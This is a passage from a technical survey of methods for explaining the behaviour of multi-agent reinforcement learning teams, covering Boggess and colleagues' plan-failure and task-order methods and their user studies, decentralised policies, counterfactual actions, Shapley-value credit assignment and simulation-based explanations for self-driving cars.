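The list of failures also depends on which repairs the program makes. In each round, it makes what looks like the smallest change and never revisits that choice. If two changes would fix the first failure equally well, one might leave the rest of the plan feasible while the other leads to a further failure. The explanation is complete for the repairs the program made, but a user might have preferred different ones.

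### Running times

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in twelve cases across four environments, with one feasible and one infeasible query in each. The table shows the largest case in each environment.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Feasible query | Infeasible query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Collecting food | 5 | 5 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 | 8 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
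| Doors with pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

They describe these times as seconds, though the last is about two minutes, which is still practical for somebody planning a mission. The shortest infeasible query, for three rescue robots, took 2.2 seconds.

In the case with pressure plates, the program needed only 1.4 seconds to confirm a feasible plan for nine agents, so the extra runs and the explanations must account for nearly all of the 126.8 seconds. Nine agents and five tasks give 45 features, and a formula over 45 features has about $3 \times 10^{21}$ possible terms. No program could examine them all. Comparing the targets with a single state, as Kraus describes, may keep the calculation manageable.

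The experiments don't show how much of the increase is due to larger teams. Boggess and colleagues gave the larger cases more failures, from one in the smallest to three in the largest, and each failure adds a round of repairs. They also report no running times for the extended precondition search, so the two methods can't be compared on speed.

### The study with 88 people

Boggess and colleagues then compared the explanations themselves. They recruited 88 people through university mailing lists. Each participant used both methods, and half started with each one. For every question, participants saw the team's own plan, an alternative that the team couldn't follow, and an explanation of why not. They then decided whether a third plan was feasible by choosing "yes", "no" or "not sure". Each method had four questions, two in which the alternative plan had a single failure and two in which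 it had several.

Participants answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with explanations from the new method, and 0.6 with explanations from the extended search. The difference was highly significant, but the two methods differ in more than one way. The new method explains every failure, while the extended search explains only the first, as the original search was designed to do.

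In the published sample question, the alternative is the plan from the worked example, with the obstacle first and robot I rescuing the victim alone. The third plan puts the fire first but still has robot I rescuing the victim alone. Participants who saw both explanations could tell that it would fail. Those who saw only the first learned that the fire had to come before the obstacle, and the third plan satisfied that condition, so the sensible answer was "yes", which was wrong. Boggess and colleagues write that nobody could answer this question correctly without the second explanation.

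This probably explains why the score was so low. Someone choosing among the three answers at random would average 1.33 correct, more than twice the participants' average, so the explanations from the extended search seem to have misled people.

However, explaining only the first failure can't account for the whole difference. The new method could have gained at most 2 points on the two questions with several failures, and the total difference was 2.5 points. At least 0.5 points must therefore come from the two questions with a single failure, where explaining only the first failure leaves nothing out. The missing cooperation requirements are a likely reason, but the extended search may also have found too few successes, removed interchangeable partners, or named an irrelevant concept. Some of the difference could also come from the plans, which differed between the two methods, although Boggess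 and colleagues describe them as similarly difficult.

The study therefore supports the new method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of including cooperation. Separate scores for the questions with one failure would have helped. A better test would let the extended search repair the plan and continue, so that both methods explained every failure. It would also give the extended search the "or" clauses from Sreedharan and colleagues' appendix. *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, 2025) presents the temporal method as an improvement on single-agent methods such as Sreedharan and colleagues', but the later study of decentralised teams used a different baseline instead of the extended search.

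Participants' ratings differed much less between methods than their answers did. Boggess and colleagues report significantly higher ratings for the new method on understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability. They found no significant difference in completeness, reliability or trust. The results for understanding and detail are doubtful, because the test statistic reported for each is −1.6. In an ordinary two-sided test, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant.

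The result for completeness is the most surprising, because the extended search left out failures in half of the questions. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know how many failures each plan had, so they couldn't tell that anything was missing. Such ratings may therefore be a poor way to find out whether an explanation omits something important. For reliability and trust, Boggess and colleagues point out that the explanations were mostly about missing preconditions. Someone who learns that robot I needs help with a victim, for example, still doesn't know how often the rescue succeeds once robot III arrives.

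## Teams whose members see only part of the state

The team methods described so far explain a centralised policy, which reads the joint state and chooses every robot's action. Running such a policy requires constant communication, which a team in a collapsed building may not have. Without it, each robot has to act on what it can sense itself.

### One policy per agent

Decentralised policies are separate policies, one per agent, each of which reads only that agent's own information. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines an agent's policy as a map from its history $h_i$, the observations and actions it has had so far, to an action or to probabilities over actions. The joint policy is the product of the separate ones:

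$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

This form limits how agents can coordinate. A centralised policy can use a single coin toss to send two robots both left or both right. With separate policies, each robot's direction depends on its own coin toss, so the robots split up half the time unless their histories contain a shared cue for which way to go.

Policies that use only the latest observation are easier to find, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

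A team with decentralised policies may have been trained centrally or separately. In central training, the learning program can use information that the agents won't have later, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. In decentralised training, each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Either way, the finished policy uses only local information, but it may still rely on how a teammate usually behaves. For example, if ground robot 2 always came to the obstacle during training, ground robot 1 may have learned to go there and rely on robot 2's help, without observing whether robot 2 is on its way.

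### What a robot can't see

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write each step of such a team's behaviour as a set of equations. Leaving out the random terms, the state $S_t$ affects agent $i$'s action $A_{i,t}$ through this chain:

$$S_t \;\to\; O_{i,t} \;\to\; I_{i,t} \;\to\; A_{i,t}.$$

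At time $t$, agent $i$ observes $O_{i,t}$ and combines it with what it remembers to form its information state $I_{i,t}$. No arrow leads directly from the state to the action, so a change to the joint state can alter an agent's choice only if it changes what the agent observes or remembers.

Suppose ground robot 1 stands in the middle of a five-by-five grid and sees only the adjacent cells to the north, south, east and west. It has no memory, and robots can't share a cell. If ground robot 2 moves from one corner to the opposite corner, the joint state changes by eight cells, but robot 1's observation stays the same, so it acts as before. The table counts all the ways to place robot 1's two teammates.

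| Teammates in view | Arrangements | Different observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 1 |
| One | 160 | 8 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

A search for states in which robot 1 acts differently would therefore need to query its policy on only 21 observations, although there are 552 arrangements. Decentralised policies make the search easier when the question is about a single agent.

Partial views also limit what the explanation can truthfully include. In an earlier example, ground robot 1 waited beside an obstacle when alone and removed it when ground robot 2 was also beside the obstacle. With a one-cell view and no memory, no policy can do this. Two cells that border the obstacle never border each other, so robot 1 can't see whether its partner has arrived. It can wait in both cases or try to remove the obstacle in both.

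If the robot keeps trying, its partner's arrival determines when the attempt succeeds but does not influence the decision to try. An operator who sees the whole map could easily confuse what makes the attempt succeed with what makes the robot try. The cooperation requirement depends on the joint state, while the robot's choice depends on its observation. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, proves more generally that an agent can always choose a valid action only if all the situations that look the same to it share a valid action.

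If a robot has memory, its actions can also depend on past observations. Suppose robot 1 remembers passing robot 2 three steps ago. Moving robot 2 now still has no effect on robot 1's present action, but a different position for robot 2 three steps ago might have changed it. The search then has to cover histories, and with 21 possible observations at each step, there are 9,261 sequences of three, many of which could never occur. Gajcin's RACCER-Rewind, which searches for a different past, would suit this case better than a search that edits the present state.

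### Views that don't fit together

The reverse difficulty appears when a user asks about several agents at once. It follows from the definitions, but nobody has tested how often it arises in practice, and no published method appears to search for counterfactual observations in a team. For single agents with partial observations, *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) compares the agent's policy with alternatives that the user provides.

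Let $\Omega_i(\mathbf{x})$ be what agent $i$ observes in the joint state $\mathbf{x}$. A program could search each agent's observations separately and return the nearest observation $o'_i$ in which agent $i$ takes the action the user wants. Each $o'_i$ may be possible on its own even when no joint state $\mathbf{x}'$ satisfies $\Omega_i(\mathbf{x}') = o'_i$ for every agent.

Counterfactual observations for different team members can contradict each other, even in a team of two. Suppose robot 1 would start a task if it saw robot 2 to the north, and robot 2 would start if it saw robot 1 to the east. These observations cannot both occur, because if robot 2 is north of robot 1, then robot 1 is south of robot 2. Each robot can see the other in one of four directions or not at all, which gives 25 combinations of views, but only five can occur.

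Checking every pair of agents isn't always enough either. Suppose three robots share two fire extinguishers, and each robot would go to the fire if it observed that it was carrying one. Any two robots can observe this at once, but all three can't. Heng calls this kind of failure non-realizability, and uses "aliasing" for different situations that look the same to the agents.

The remedy is to choose one joint state and work out every agent's observation from it. For deterministic policies without memory, and a group $C$ whose members should take the actions $a'_i$, an observation-consistent counterfactual is

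$$\mathbf{x}^{*} \in \underset{\mathbf{x}' \in X}{\arg\min}\ \bigl\{\, d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') : \pi_i(\Omega_i(\mathbf{x}')) = a'_i \ \text{for every } i \in C \,\bigr\}.$$

This brings back the large search over joint states. It also gives a more sensible distance, because "my partner is to the north" is a single change to robot 1's observation, whether the partner had to move one cell or five.

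### Merging the robots' task records

The method that Boggess and colleagues published in November 2025 works with records of completed tasks instead of searching observations or joint states. It assumes that the robots have no common clock. Each robot's record lists, in order, only the tasks it took part in. Robots that do a task together finish it at the same moment, which links their records.

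The program merges the records from one run into a Hasse diagram, a graph of which tasks came before which others:

1. It creates a starting point and then goes through each robot's tasks in order.
2. If a task is already in the diagram, it adds the robot's name to it. Otherwise, it adds the task.
3. It draws an arrow to each task from the robot's previous task, or from the starting point if the task was the robot's first.
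4. It deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

The records below are invented to match the sample answers that Boggess and colleagues give.

| Robot | Tasks in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | B |
| 2 | A, C, D |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | C, E |

Robots 1 and 3 do B together, and robots 2 and 4 do C together. Robot 4's record produces an arrow from the start to C, but the program deletes it because robot 2's record already leads there through A. The result is

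$$\text{start} \to A \to C, \qquad C \to D, \qquad C \to E, \qquad \text{start} \to B.$$

We know C came after A because robot 2 did both. D and E came after C, but their order is unknown. The order of B and C is also unknown, because no robot took part in both and no other shared task connects them.

Boggess and colleagues prove that every path through such a diagram preserves each robot's order, and that each robot's whole sequence lies on some path. The proof covers a single run, but to answer questions, the program combines diagrams from many runs (100 in the experiments).

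### What must hold and what may

For a question about C, the program marks every task whose order relative to C is unknown as uncertain. It then uses the same Boolean minimisation as the 2022 method to find what distinguishes successful cases, with "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are uncertain. The program's answer to the question of when robots 2 and 4 do C is that A must be completed and B may need to be. The answer also includes the condition that both robots must complete C, which only restates the question.

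Suppose the user asks why robots 2 and 4 don't do C when only A is complete. The program compares the user's situation with the cases in which those robots did C. In those cases, it treats tasks that may or may not be complete as complete, to avoid missing a requirement. The comparison below leaves out the features that merely record C itself.

| Case | A complete | B complete |
|---|---|---|
| The user's situation | yes | no |
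| Robots 2 and 4 do C | yes | uncertain, treated as yes |

B is the only difference, so the answer is that B may need to be completed first.

The word "may" is needed here because the program's own assumption made B the only difference. Perhaps nothing is missing and the robots are still on their way, or perhaps robot 4 hasn't noticed C. The program can't identify either reason, because its features record completed tasks but not what the robots observe. The method handles the uncertainty about task order that decentralised policies create, but it doesn't explain how a robot's limited view affects its choices.

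To answer questions about what happens next, the program lists the tasks directly after C as certain and the unordered tasks as possible. In the example, D and E follow C, and B may too.

### Eight nodes against 534

As a baseline, Boggess and colleagues used the approach mentioned earlier, which starts from one graph of task sequences per robot, explains each robot separately and merges the answers. The table compares the two approaches on the largest case in each environment, for teams that trained centrally.

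| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Nodes, team diagram | Nodes, separate graphs | Team answer: must | Team answer: may | Joined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Doors with pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The last three columns give the number of conditions in answers to "when" questions. The baseline has no "may" category, so it presents all its conditions as certain.

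The difference in nodes is less impressive than it looks, because a team diagram shows one run while the separate graphs combine 100. In every row, a team diagram has one node per task plus one for the starting point. In the search-and-rescue case, the 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534. Boggess and colleagues point out that the diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can still put the tasks in different orders. They suggest showing users the most frequent diagram, which doesn't help here because each diagram occurred only once.

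The counts of conditions are a fairer comparison, because both methods draw on 100 runs. The team method's answers are shorter in every environment. In the warehouse, however, its answer has 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which Boggess and colleagues attribute to highly asynchronous execution. If the robots mostly deliver items alone, few shared tasks connect their records, so nearly all of one robot's actions can't be ordered relative to the others' actions. An operator would learn almost nothing from this answer, although it is less misleading than the baseline's, which presents 267 conditions as certain.

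The results were similar for teams whose members trained separately. The method uses only records of behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how the policies were trained. Separate training failed to converge in some of the larger environments, and Boggess and colleagues used smaller ones for food collection and the warehouse. In search and rescue, which has only seven tasks, the answer to a question about what happens next contained one certain task and seven possible ones, so it ruled out little or nothing.

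### The study with 21 people

Boggess and colleagues tested the answers on 21 people recruited through university mailing lists, using a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each participant used both methods and answered two questions of each type per method.

The team method's advantage held for all three question types, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what" questions. When the same people try both methods, the effect size is roughly their average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between them, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. There were only two questions per type, so nobody could improve by more than two correct answers, and effects this large mean that most people improved by similar amounts.

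The questions suited a method that lists possibilities. One published explanation is that after robot 2 checks the stairs, the victim will be rescued, the obstacle will be removed, and the fire may be fought. Participants then had to select every task that *could* come next. The baseline lists only certain successors, so a participant who relied on it would have had no reason to select a task whose order was uncertain. The study shows that people can use a short "may" list correctly, but it didn't test them on anything like the warehouse answer.

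Participants also rated the team method's answers higher on all seven measures, including completeness and trust, and took no longer to respond. In the study of summaries, which had 20 participants, the effect on correct answers was smaller (0.96), and only the completeness rating was significantly higher. Both studies had few participants, most of them young (the average ages were 24 and 22.55), and all the teams worked in simulated grid worlds. For "when" and "why not" questions, someone also had to choose the relevant features beforehand.

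### Order is evidence, not proof

The labels "must" and "may" depend on whose records connect, which can differ from what a task requires. Suppose robots 1 and 3 do B by clearing an obstacle that blocks the way to C. Robots 2 and 4 can't reach C until B is complete, but B gets only the label "may" because no robot took part in both tasks. The opposite error, described earlier for habitual partners, is that A gets the label "must" even if robot 2 does it first only because it is on the way.

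A single run in which C clearly came before B shows that C can succeed without B, but seeing A come first, even in many runs, doesn't prove that C requires A. In a simulator, a program could record the time of every task and fill in many of the unknown orders. To find out whether C requires A, somebody would still have to prevent A and see whether the robots can do C.

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *MEASE*. Their method does use a common clock, and condenses recorded runs into a timetable of joint actions. In a battle from the game StarCraft II, four tanks that followed the timetable won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the trained policy. When the researchers removed the moves in which the tanks spread out before the fight, the win rate fell to 19.8%. This is direct evidence that spreading out mattered, at least for tanks that otherwise kept to the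 timetable. The scenario had little randomness, which helps a fixed timetable work. Tanks that follow a timetable act the same whatever they observe, so the test can't show which observations led the original policy to spread them out.

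## What would have happened if one agent had acted differently

In the tank experiment, Wai and colleagues changed what the team did but kept the starting situation the same. One can ask the same kind of question about a single decision, such as whether the mission would have gone better if ground robot 1 had driven to the obstacle at the fourth step. The answer describes the outcome of a different action rather than a counterfactual state.

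### Another action, then the usual policy

The simplest method of this kind is COViz, which shows what happened after a simulated car acted beside what would have happened if it had taken its second-choice action. Amitai and colleagues tested whether seeing both futures, over seven steps, helps people work out what an agent prioritizes: changing lanes, driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane.

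In the first study, 115 people compared these preferences for three agents. Those who saw COViz's videos made 42% of the comparisons correctly. Those who saw bar charts of the rewards that the agent expected from each action got 45% right, and those who saw both videos and charts got 64%, significantly more than with either alone. People who saw only clips of the agent driving got 31%. In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. They again did best with the combination, although 53% ranked it last.

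An agent can often easily undo one forced action. When the agent strongly preferred its best action to the alternative, the car tended to steer straight back to its original path, and the two futures looked almost identical. Amitai and colleagues therefore chose moments where the two futures ended in states of very different value. They suggest that later versions could force a sequence of actions.

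The same problem would affect a team. Suppose two robots are about to remove an obstacle for a reward of 1, and the program makes one of them pause for a step. If they can still remove it one step later, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the reward to 0.9, a loss of only 0.1. The comparison measures only the effect of a short delay, even though the obstacle could not have been removed without that robot's help.

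### The best sequence with a few changes

A bad outcome may take several changes to put right. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative sequence that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ actions. Their program works backwards from the end of the run. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the highest expected reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and $c$ changes still available. If $a_t$ is the action that the agent took at this step, then

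$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Bigl\{ R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \max_{a \neq a_t}\Bigl[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The program either keeps the observed action and all its remaining changes, or switches to another action and uses one up.

$P_\tau$ is the probability that an action would have led to a particular state, given what happened at that step of the real run $\tau$. An ordinary simulation draws new random events every time, whereas $P_\tau$ is based on what can be inferred about those events from the real run.

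Working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently requires an assumption that no data can check. Suppose a robot's push works half the time but failed on this occasion. A different kind of push also works half the time, but those rates aren't enough to determine whether it would have worked here.

- If the same gust of wind would have spoiled both pushes, the answer is no.
- If the wind that spoiled one would have helped the other, the answer is yes.
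- If their luck is unrelated, the probability is one half.

No number of recorded pushes can rule out any of the three possibilities, because the robot can never try both actions at the same moment. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-max causal model, under which the answer here is no.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 patients in therapy for depression. Each action was the theme of a weekly session, and the reward was higher when symptoms were milder. For 20% of the patients, the best changes of theme would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3%. They take these modest gains as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. For one patient, changing the theme of up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome by 9.5%. The method mostly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially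 when the patient began to get worse. A researcher in clinical psychology found these changes sensible, but nobody tested whether such explanations help therapists.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) relies less on a single causal model. It calculates lower and upper bounds on $P_\tau$ that allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from data, and for every causal model that meets two plausibility conditions. One condition is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative history. The program then looks for the fewest changes that reach a target average reward even in the worst case within these bounds.

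In one run, an agent on a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action keeps the agent out of the fire in most of the alternative runs, but it doesn't reach the goal in any of them. With two changes, it reaches the goal in more than 60% of runs. The number of changes an explanation needs therefore depends on whether the user wants to know how the agent could have avoided the fire or how it could have reached the goal.

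The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. In Frozen Lake, Lally and colleagues used it to derive policies with an average worst-case reward of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the robust method. The test favours the robust method, which optimises the worst case directly, but the gap shows how much an explanation can depend on the choice of causal model. Both methods treat the decisions as a single agent's.

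### What the teammates do in the meantime

For a team, saying that robot 1 acts differently leaves open what the other robots do. There are three possible rules:

- *Fixed actions.* The teammates repeat what they did in the real run.
- *Own policies.* The teammates respond, through their policies, to whatever the changed action leads to.
- *Joint change.* A whole group of agents takes different actions together.

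Suppose two ground robots stand beside an obstacle, and each acts once, either pushing or waiting. The team receives a reward of 1 if both push and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the reward would change if one or both robots switched actions.

| What happened | Reward | Only robot 1 switches | Only robot 2 switches | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pushed | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both waited | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
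| Only robot 1 pushed | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

If both robots pushed, the team earned 1, but it would have earned nothing if either had waited. Adding the two losses gives 2, which is more than the team earned. If both waited, neither robot could have gained anything by acting differently on its own. A user who checks the robots one at a time would conclude that nothing could have been done, but the team would have gained 1 if both had pushed.

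With only one step, the first two rules give the same result, because the robots choose at the same moment and can't respond to each other. With more steps, the results can differ. Suppose each robot's policy is to push only if the other robot pushed in the previous step, and that both are waiting. If the program forces robot 1 to push once, robot 2 pushes in the next step while robot 1 waits. Robot 1 pushes in the step after that while robot 2 waits, and they keep alternating without ever pushing together. If the program forces robot 1 to push twice in a row, robot 2 joins the second push and the obstacle moves. Under the fixed-actions rule, robot 2 would keep waiting, so the obstacle wouldn't move however many times robot 1 pushed.

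A search such as the one by Tsirtsis and colleagues limits the number of changes, so applying it to a team also requires defining what counts as one change. When both robots waited, a search limited to one change finds the solution if it counts a new joint action as one change, but not if it counts each robot's action separately. The definition also affects how many alternatives there are. With four agents, five actions each, and ten steps, there are 160 ways to change one agent's action once, 12,480 ways to make exactly two such changes, and 6,240 ways to replace one joint action.

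### Dividing one reward between two robots

The Shapley value, a standard idea from game theory, solves the problem of losses that add up to too much. It considers every order in which the agents could switch their actions, records how much the reward changes when each one switches, and averages over the orders. If $v(S)$ is the change in reward when the agents in group $S$ switch, agent $i$'s share is

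$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With two robots, there are only two orders. When both waited, the first to switch gains nothing and the second gains 1. Each robot is second in one of the two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When both pushed, the first robot to withdraw causes the whole loss, so each robot's share is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. When only robot 1 pushed, its share is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and robot 2's is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$, which correctly shows that robot 2 should have acted differently. In both cases, the shares add up to the effect of the joint change.

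A user who sees only equal shares can't tell whether the task needs both robots or either could do it alone. Suppose either robot could move the obstacle alone, and both pushed. The first withdrawal then causes no loss and the second causes a loss of 1, so each share is again $-\tfrac{1}{2}$.

### A baseline from training

Researchers used alternative actions to divide credit during training before they used them for explanations. COMA, a training method by Foerster and colleagues, estimates how much better an agent's action was than what that agent would usually have done. Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, give the calculation as

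$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid o_i)\,Q\bigl(s, (a'_i, a_{-i})\bigr),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $a_{-i}$ are the actions of the others. These stay fixed while the sum runs over agent $i$'s alternatives, so COMA uses the fixed-actions rule for the current step.

If robot 1 pushes with probability 0.6 and both robots pushed, its advantage is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and training makes the push more likely. If both waited, every term is zero, so training on this experience doesn't make either robot more likely to push. The team can still learn, because the robots will sometimes push together by chance during training. But an explanation is usually about one run, so it can't rely on the robots happening to push together.

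### Randomising the less important agents

In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues measure an agent's importance by how much the reward changes when its action is replaced with a random one. Their method, EMAI, learns to randomise the actions of as many agents as possible while changing the reward as little as possible. The agents whose actions it leaves unchanged are the important ones.

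EMAI can detect some joint effects because it can randomise several agents together. Suppose both robots pushed, and a random action is a push half the time. Randomising one robot lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, and randomising both lowers it to 0.25. If both robots waited, randomising one leaves the expected reward at 0, but randomising both raises it to 0.25.

EMAI could misjudge interchangeable partners. Suppose all three rescue robots are attempting to rescue a victim, and the rescue needs the aerial robot and at least one ground robot. Randomising one ground robot does not affect the rescue, because the other is still helping, but randomising both would make it fail a quarter of the time. The least harmful choice is to randomise just one of them. EMAI might then label one ground robot important and the other unimportant, although they are in the same position. The Shapley value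 treats them equally, attributing two thirds of the rescue to the aerial robot and one sixth to each ground robot.

Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven multi-agent tasks. They report that its explanations reflected the agents' real importance more faithfully than competing methods' explanations did, and that it was more useful for understanding and repairing policies.

### Following an effect through the team

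An importance score doesn't show how an action affected the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of changing one agent's action in a recorded run into two parts. One part comes from how the agents, including the one whose action changed, would have acted afterwards. The other comes from how the new action would have changed the state.

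Their calculation goes as follows.

1. From the recorded run, infer what the random events could have been, and draw a sample of them.
2. Change the action and play the run forward with the same random events. Every agent now follows its own policy. Record the outcome, $Y_{a'}$, and all the later actions.
3. Restore the original action, but force every agent to take the later actions recorded in step 2. Record this outcome, $Y_I$.
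4. Repeat with new samples and average the outcomes. The experiments used 100 samples.

If $Y$ is the outcome of the real run, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{a'}] - Y}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_I] - Y}_{\text{through the agents}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{a'}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_I]}_{\text{through the state}}.$$

The total effect therefore follows the own-policies rule. Inferring what would have happened with the same random events requires assuming a particular kind of causal model, as Tsirtsis and colleagues also do.

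The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can override it. In one failed run, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37 come from how the AI and the clinician would have acted later, and 45 from the patient's changed condition.

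Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents. To find a group's effect, the program gives the group's members the later actions from step 2 and keeps everyone else's actions as they really were. In the sepsis run, the AI's share is 26.5% of the total effect. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses should bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame.

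### When the effect needs both parts

In the one-step obstacle task, no actions come after the changed one, so the whole effect goes through the state and both robots' shares are zero. The shares of one half come from applying the Shapley value to simultaneous actions, which this method doesn't do.

With a second step, the robots have time to respond. Suppose the aerial robot could have sent a signal that would have made both ground robots push, but it stayed silent and they waited. If they had pushed, the obstacle would have moved with or without the signal. The signal's effect of 1 therefore comes entirely through the ground robots' actions, and each ground robot is credited with half of it.

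Now suppose that a clamp holds the obstacle, and the ground robots push only after the aerial robot releases the clamp. In the real run, the aerial robot did nothing. Releasing the clamp would again have raised the reward from 0 to 1. If the ground robots had pushed with the clamp still on, nothing would have moved, so the part of the effect through the agents is 0 and the part through the state is 1. The ground robots get no share of the effect, although the obstacle would not have moved unless both had pushed.

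This happens because the method changes the agents' later actions first and the state second, so it counts an effect that needs both changes as an effect of the state. Reversing the order would attribute the same effect to the agents. The shares always sum to the total effect, but an agent's response may have been necessary even if its share is zero.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found another reason an agent can score zero in a grid world where a language model, the Planner, gives instructions to two delivery robots. In the real run, both robots picked up pink objects. When the researchers made the second robot pick up a green one, the Planner sent it to a different destination. The method attributed all of the agents' part of the effect to the second robot. The first robot scored zero because it didn't respond to the change. The Planner also scored zero, because it can't act on the environment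 directly and the method counts its influence as part of the second robot's actions. Such scores could therefore completely hide a coordinator's role in a team.

The method also divides the state's part among the steps of the run. A step scores highly if knowing its random events would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis run, knowing the patient's condition at step 13 would remove almost all of this uncertainty. The highest scores show when chance mattered most. If the environment and the policies are all deterministic, there is no uncertainty to divide.

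A larger test used 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed sepsis runs, selected because each would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. When the clinician's and the AI's effects were measured separately, their sum differed from the agents' combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it.

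These results show that the scores behave sensibly, but no users judged whether the scores help. The selection also left out every failure that no single change was likely to prevent, such as when two robots both waited. Calculating the scores exactly requires considering every group of agents, which is impractical for a large team, but Triantafyllou and colleagues point to sampling methods that need far fewer groups.

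### Other drivers, other plans

Two methods for self-driving cars explain why a vehicle acted as it did by simulating alternatives. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, CEMA, which goes back to a moment before the action and simulates 100 alternative worlds from there. In each, CEMA samples a goal and a path for every other vehicle from predictions of what they might do, and the car plans its own route. CEMA then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to find which features of the other vehicles' behaviour go together with the action.

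In CEMA, several other vehicles can behave differently at once, and they neither repeat their actions nor respond to one forced change, so the method doesn't fit any of the three rules exactly. CEMA also gives every reachable goal and path a small probability, so its worlds include unusual behaviour. For a rescue team, this would help separate habits from requirements, because some worlds would contain partners that the policy rarely uses.

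In one scenario, a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. CEMA's explanation is that the car reaches its goal sooner by changing lanes than by staying in its lane, because the other vehicle is slowing down. Its explanations agreed with those of experts in four scenarios, and it still found the main causes when there were 20 vehicles.

Two hundred people then rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones that other participants had written. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant. People who had read both kinds of explanation trusted self-driving cars slightly more than people who had not yet read any, but this difference can't be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone.

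CEMA's model gives each feature a separate weight, which makes some cooperation requirements hard to express. For example, one robot might act only when both of its partners are present, while another acts when either is present. Both partners get a positive weight in each case, and the two cases differ mainly in the model's constant term, so a ranking of causes would be the same for both.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, which uses a language model to select which alternatives to simulate. The model can make a vehicle perform a different manoeuvre, remove or add a vehicle, or look up what a vehicle did. After a forced manoeuvre, the other vehicles continue under their own policies. The model can use each result to choose another simulation, for up to ten rounds, before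 writing its explanation.

AXIS was tested with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model acted as judge, comparing the explanations with an expert's and scoring them from 1 to 5. AXIS improved the average score for all five models, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points, compared with asking the same model to explain the scenario without simulations. With AXIS, the judge also predicted the vehicle's goal more accurately for four models, but its predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three.

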